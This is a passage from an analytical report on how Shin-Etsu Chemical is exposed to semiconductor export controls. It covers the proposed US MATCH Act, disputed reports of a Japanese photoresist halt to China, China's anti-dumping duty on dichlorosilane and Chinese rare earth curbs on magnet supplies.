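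As of 4 December the MATCH Act was still a proposal, and congressional leaders had not yet released the final text of the package. It was therefore unknown whether the text kept the same definition of "applicable item", and a small change to that definition could determine whether the act covers Japanese photoresist. If the package became law in the second half of December, the 150 days would end in the second half of May 2027.

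### The case for the bill and the objections

The sponsors argue that American companies lose sales to foreign rivals while China still gets the machines it needs. Servicing is the clearest example. According to ChinaTalk, Tokyo Electron and ASML can still maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but American toolmakers cannot. Some experts it cites believe these machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could carry on without their present employers. Replacing lithography machines would be much harder.

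Servicing matters to Shin-Etsu even if the final law leaves materials out. A factory with broken machines makes fewer chips, so it needs fewer wafers and less photoresist. The softer rule in the December version reduces this risk, but the size of the reduction depends on how readily the United States would give permission.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that a US mandate would offend allies' sense of sovereignty, invite Chinese retaliation and push China to develop its own tools faster. It also predicts that cutting off Chinese memory makers would worsen a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Its argument that Japan and the Netherlands cannot impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement is less convincing, because Japan did so in 2023 with the 23 items.

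CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) supports the bill and considers it worth the diplomatic strain. It accepts that allies have reason to be frustrated, since Washington asks them to give up revenue from China while American companies can still sell some AI chips there. It adds that China already learns from the foreign companies that sell and service machines there, so keeping the current rules would also help China develop its own machines.

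The Dutch government considered the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 18 November in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. A week later, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that the government was focused on stopping the bill, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell (2026) in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

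It is unclear whether Japan's government has objected publicly. CSIS expects it to share many of the Dutch concerns but quotes no Japanese official. To satisfy the bill as introduced, Japan would also have to change more than its equipment list. It would need a control on all applicable items going to the listed factories, or measures with the same practical effect. Such a control would probably have to cover photoresist and wafers, and METI chose not to adopt one of that kind in 2023.

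## Shin-Etsu's China sales, the reported photoresist halts and China's duties

### What the company's accounts show about China

Japan's list controls left Shin-Etsu free to sell plain wafers and ArF photoresist to China, but the company's accounts show little about how those sales have gone. Its latest securities report divides sales among Japan, the United States and "other", which includes China. An older Shin-Etsu profile has a narrower region, Asia and Oceania, but this also includes markets such as Taiwan and South Korea.

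Total sales were ¥2,074 billion in the year to March 2022. The table covers the four years since then, in billions of yen.

| Year to March | Total sales | Electronics materials | Region that includes China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,809 | 876 | Asia and Oceania: 805 | 29% |
| 2024 | 2,415 | 850 | All countries except Japan: 1,894 | 78% |
| 2025 | 2,561 | 934 | All except Japan and the US: 1,242 | 49% |
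| 2026 | 2,574 | 1,016 | All except Japan and the US: 1,319 | 51% |

These figures show only that China's share was below 29% in the year to March 2023, not whether it has risen or fallen since.

Even an exact figure for Shin-Etsu's China sales would combine chip materials with PVC, silicones, cellulose products and magnets. The three Chinese subsidiaries the company names in its 2026 report deal in silicones and plastic products. The report gives no China sales figure for wafers or photoresist. Shin-Etsu includes both in its electronics materials segment, along with rare earth magnets and packaging materials for LEDs.

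Plants in Japan accounted for 82% of that segment's sales in the year to March 2026, so METI's controls could cover most of the business. The group also makes photoresist in Taiwan, and METI does not license exports from there.

Management has said much more about Chinese overproduction than about export controls. Shin-Etsu Chemical's *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2024* (2024) attributes pressure on PVC prices to exports by Chinese manufacturers. The 2026 report says excess exports from China will probably continue in several markets. It mentions import and export rules only in a general list of risks, which says changes in such laws could greatly affect results. Quartr's *Shin-Etsu Chemical (4063) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025) mentions export controls, but these are new Chinese ones.

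### Controls, the chip cycle and local suppliers

The United States introduced its chip controls in October 2022, and Shin-Etsu dates the chip market's downturn to the same autumn, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. In the year to March 2024, however, the company's sales fell most in products that the chip controls do not cover. Sales fell by 23% in the segment that includes PVC and by 14% in the one that includes silicones, but by only 3% in electronics materials.

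Japan's own controls took effect on 23 July 2023. Shin-Etsu Chemical's *2025年３月期 決算短信〔日本基準〕（連結）* (2025) reports electronics materials sales of ¥220.5 billion in April to June, ¥204.3 billion in July to September and ¥217.7 billion in October to December. The dip was brief, and the new Japanese list did not include the segment's main chip materials. Controls on machines could still reduce demand for wafers by slowing construction of Chinese factories, but that effect would take longer to appear.

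The segment's sales then rose with the chip market. They grew by 10% in the year to March 2025, when management called the recovery patchy, and by 9% the next year, when it described AI-related demand as booming. Memory chips went from a glut in early 2025 to severe shortages by the third quarter, according to the research firm Omdia, cited by Caixin Global (2026). If Shin-Etsu lost chip-material sales in China during this period, it more than made up for them elsewhere.

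Chinese factories are also buying more from local suppliers, and the clearest evidence is a fall in Japanese equipment sales. Five Japanese companies, including Tokyo Electron and Advantest, sold ¥1.47 trillion of equipment in China in the year to March 2026, 12% less than the year before. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited these figures from Nikkei Asia, which said the decline was the first ever and attributed it to Beijing's promotion of domestic industry.

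That explanation is probably incomplete. Sales in China of machines that form circuits on wafers fell by nearly 20% at three of the companies, according to TrendForce (2026), while Advantest, which makes testing equipment, sold about 20% more there. Japan's controls mainly cover the machines that form circuits, so both the controls and local competition could have contributed to the decline.

The equipment figures are a poor guide to Shin-Etsu's position in materials. Chinese companies such as National Silicon Industry Group and Eswin already make 300 mm wafers, and chipmakers can also choose among several foreign suppliers. Photoresist is harder to replace, although among Chinese makers Kempur sells KrF photoresist and Nata has developed ArF products. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) describes a Chinese industry that started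 two decades late and was still struggling in 2022. It cites an estimate in Taiwan's Commercial Times that Japan controls over 70% of the world photoresist market.

Without separate China figures for wafers and photoresist, it is impossible to say how much business Shin-Etsu has lost to these rivals. The growth of the whole segment rules out a large overall loss, but Shin-Etsu may still have lost a smaller amount of business in China.

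### Reports of a photoresist halt

Reports that Japanese suppliers had cut off photoresist circulated in early 2023, in late 2025 and again in June 2026.

The origin of the early 2023 reports is unclear. The January understanding with the United States and the Netherlands was unpublished, so people could speculate about whether it covered materials. But METI's draft list of 31 March added no photoresist, and Nishimura said the measure was not an embargo. The new list therefore did not impose a general legal ban, although this does not show how each supplier handled each order.

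The reports of November and December 2025 followed a diplomatic dispute. In November Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that the Japanese military could intervene in a conflict over Taiwan. By 3 December TrendForce was relaying claims from the Commercial Times, which it called rumours, that Japan had tightened controls on photoresist.

Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* went further, citing foreign media reports of a complete suspension. The South Korean outlet said there was evidence that Japan had effectively halted shipments, and it expected disruption at the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT. Both outlets were relaying other media reports, so their articles do not independently confirm a halt.

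Japan's known revisions to its export control list that winter did not add photoresist. A less public restriction is still possible, because METI can tell an individual exporter to apply for a licence under the catch-all controls, and a company can decline orders on its own. It is unclear whether METI or the suppliers publicly responded to the 2025 or 2026 reports.

Shin-Etsu's annual results show no sign of a halt. Management said it had increased sales of photoresist in the year to March 2026, which included the four months after the rumours began. But that statement covers all countries, and strong demand from makers of AI chips elsewhere could have offset a loss in China.

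### The claim of 111.3 tonnes

According to the June 2026 version, China's photoresist imports from Japan fell from 2,200 tonnes to 111.3 tonnes in the first quarter, a drop of 95%. It is unclear who first published these figures or which customs category they use.

Murashige's average for Japan's photoresist exports to China, which includes other photographic chemicals, is 16,000 tons a year, or about 4,000 a quarter. The claim's starting figure is a little over half of that quarterly amount, so it may cover a narrower category. If so, importers or customs officers could have produced much of the apparent fall by classifying goods under another code. This is only a possible explanation, and Murashige's older average cannot show what happened in 2026.

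Even if imports from Japan did fall, sales by Japanese companies would not necessarily have fallen as much, because Chinese statistics should count photoresist from Shin-Etsu's Taiwanese plant as an import from Taiwan. Stockpiling after the December rumours could also have lowered purchases in the following months, although photoresist spoils too quickly for large stocks to last.

Two other pieces of evidence count against a near-total halt:

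- Chinese factories would have run short within months. Yet The Next Web's *China put a 99.2% duty on a chemical chip fabs need* (2026) still described Chinese memory makers in September as heavy buyers of another Japanese chip chemical, dichlorosilane.
- Shin-Etsu did not forecast a slump. Quartr's *Shin-Etsu Chemical (4063) Q1 2027 earnings summary*, which covers April to June 2026, gives a sales forecast of ¥2.7 trillion for the full year, up 4.9%.

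The forecast is weak evidence because photoresist sales in China are only one part of a large group's business. Caixin Global's June report that Japan's chip exports to China were surging is also weak evidence, because it concerns chips rather than photoresist. A large fall in one customs category is possible, but Chinese factories are unlikely to have received 95% less photoresist from Japanese suppliers. Checking the claim would require monthly Chinese import and Japanese export figures for the same category, along with figures for imports from the suppliers' plants in other countries.

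### China's duty on dichlorosilane

China's action against dichlorosilane, by contrast, is an official measure that names Shin-Etsu. On 8 December 2025, a Chinese producer, Tangshan Sunfar Electronic Materials, asked for an anti-dumping inquiry, and China's commerce ministry opened one on 7 January 2026. Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, usually its price in the exporter's home market.

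Chinese producers submitted evidence that the price of Japanese dichlorosilane fell 31% between 2022 and 2024 while import volumes grew overall, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Sunfar put Japan's average share of the Chinese market over that period at nearly 72%, TrendForce (2026) reported.

The ministry examined prices from July 2024 to June 2025, and harm to Chinese producers from January 2022 to June 2025. On 7 September it made a preliminary finding of dumping. From the next day, importers had to leave a cash deposit with customs:

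| Exporter | Deposit, as a share of import value |
|---|---|
| Shin-Etsu Chemical | 99.2% |
| Denal Silane (a joint venture of Denka and Air Liquide) | 80.8% |
| All other Japanese exporters | 99.2% |

The rates reflect the dumping margin that the ministry assigned to each company, according to Xinhua's *China imposes provisional anti-dumping measures on Japanese dichlorosilane* (2026). The margin is normally worked out as follows:

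margin = (normal value − export price) / import value

A rate of 99.2% therefore means the ministry put the normal value at roughly twice the price in China. On a shipment worth ¥10 million, the Chinese importer must deposit ¥9.92 million, not counting any tax. Customs can refund the deposit if the ministry decides against the duty in its final ruling.

In the short term, such a deposit may be less effective at stopping goods than a licence requirement, although The Next Web argues that the two are equally effective. A licence refusal blocks a sale, whereas a factory can still buy the gas if it pays the deposit. Some factories may have to, because Japan has supplied most of the market and a chipmaker needs months to approve a new source of a very pure gas. Over time, though, the duty gives Sunfar a large price advantage and Chinese factories a reason to switch.

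The motive for the duty is disputed. *China Imposes Antidumping Measure on Chip Material from Japan*, a report on Nippon.com, describes it as part of what is believed to be a Chinese pressure campaign against Japan. The inquiry began soon after Beijing tightened other trade restrictions in response to Takaichi's remarks. But The Next Web points out that such petitions take months to prepare, so Sunfar may have started before the remarks. The fall in prices also gave Sunfar a commercial reason to complain. The political dispute may have affected how the ministry handled the case even if it was not why Sunfar brought it.

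Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, protested and said Tokyo would respond appropriately. The government was also studying the effect on Japanese companies, according to Fortune (2026). Japan could take the case to the World Trade Organization, according to Geopolitechs' *China Launches Anti-Dumping Investigation into Japanese Semiconductor Materials Used in Chip Manufacturing*. The ministry's final ruling is due before 7 January 2027, though the deadline could be extended by six months, according to Particle News.

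Any sales Shin-Etsu loses to the dichlorosilane duty would probably be small for the group as a whole. The company publishes no sales figure for the chemical and does not list it among its main products. Every ¥1 billion of lost sales would equal about 0.04% of the group's ¥2.57 trillion total. A similar duty on wafers or photoresist would be far more serious for Shin-Etsu, but it would also raise costs for the Chinese chipmakers that Beijing wants to support.

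### Rare earths for magnets

China can also put pressure on Shin-Etsu through the materials the company buys. Shin-Etsu makes rare earth magnets for cars, hard disks, wind turbines and industrial motors. The strongest common type is made mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. Makers often add a little dysprosium or terbium, two "heavy" rare earths, so the magnet keeps its strength in a hot motor.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for certain heavy rare earths and magnets containing them. Japan's magnet makers are the largest outside China but depend overwhelmingly on Chinese heavy rare earths, according to Business Recorder's *China's rare earths curbs extend pressure on supply to Japan* (2026).

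The dispute over Taiwan made matters worse. In January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users. It imposed further dual-use controls on Japanese companies in the following months. The squeeze on supply extended well beyond military users. In May, China's exports to Japan of several rare earths used in powerful magnets were negligible, according to trade data reported in Reuters' *China's rare earths curbs extend pressure on supply to Japan* (2026).

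Shin-Etsu had been preparing for a shortage. In April 2024 it said it wanted to mass-produce magnets without heavy rare earths as soon as possible, and in its 2026 report it said it was already recycling magnets. Magnets without dysprosium or terbium would avoid the elements in shortest supply, but they would still need neodymium, and China dominates neodymium refining too. Making magnets abroad only partly helps, because the April 2025 licence requirement applies to exports from China to every country, including Vietnam, where Shin-Etsu has a magnet plant with 2,158 workers.

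Shin-Etsu does not publish separate magnet sales, so the cost of the shortage is unknown. Its sales of electronics materials grew in the year to March 2026 even though China's licence requirement was in force for almost all of it, but growth in wafers and photoresist could have hidden a decline in magnets. Shin-Etsu is probably more exposed in magnets than in dichlorosilane, because magnets are one of its main products and a missing ingredient can stop production.
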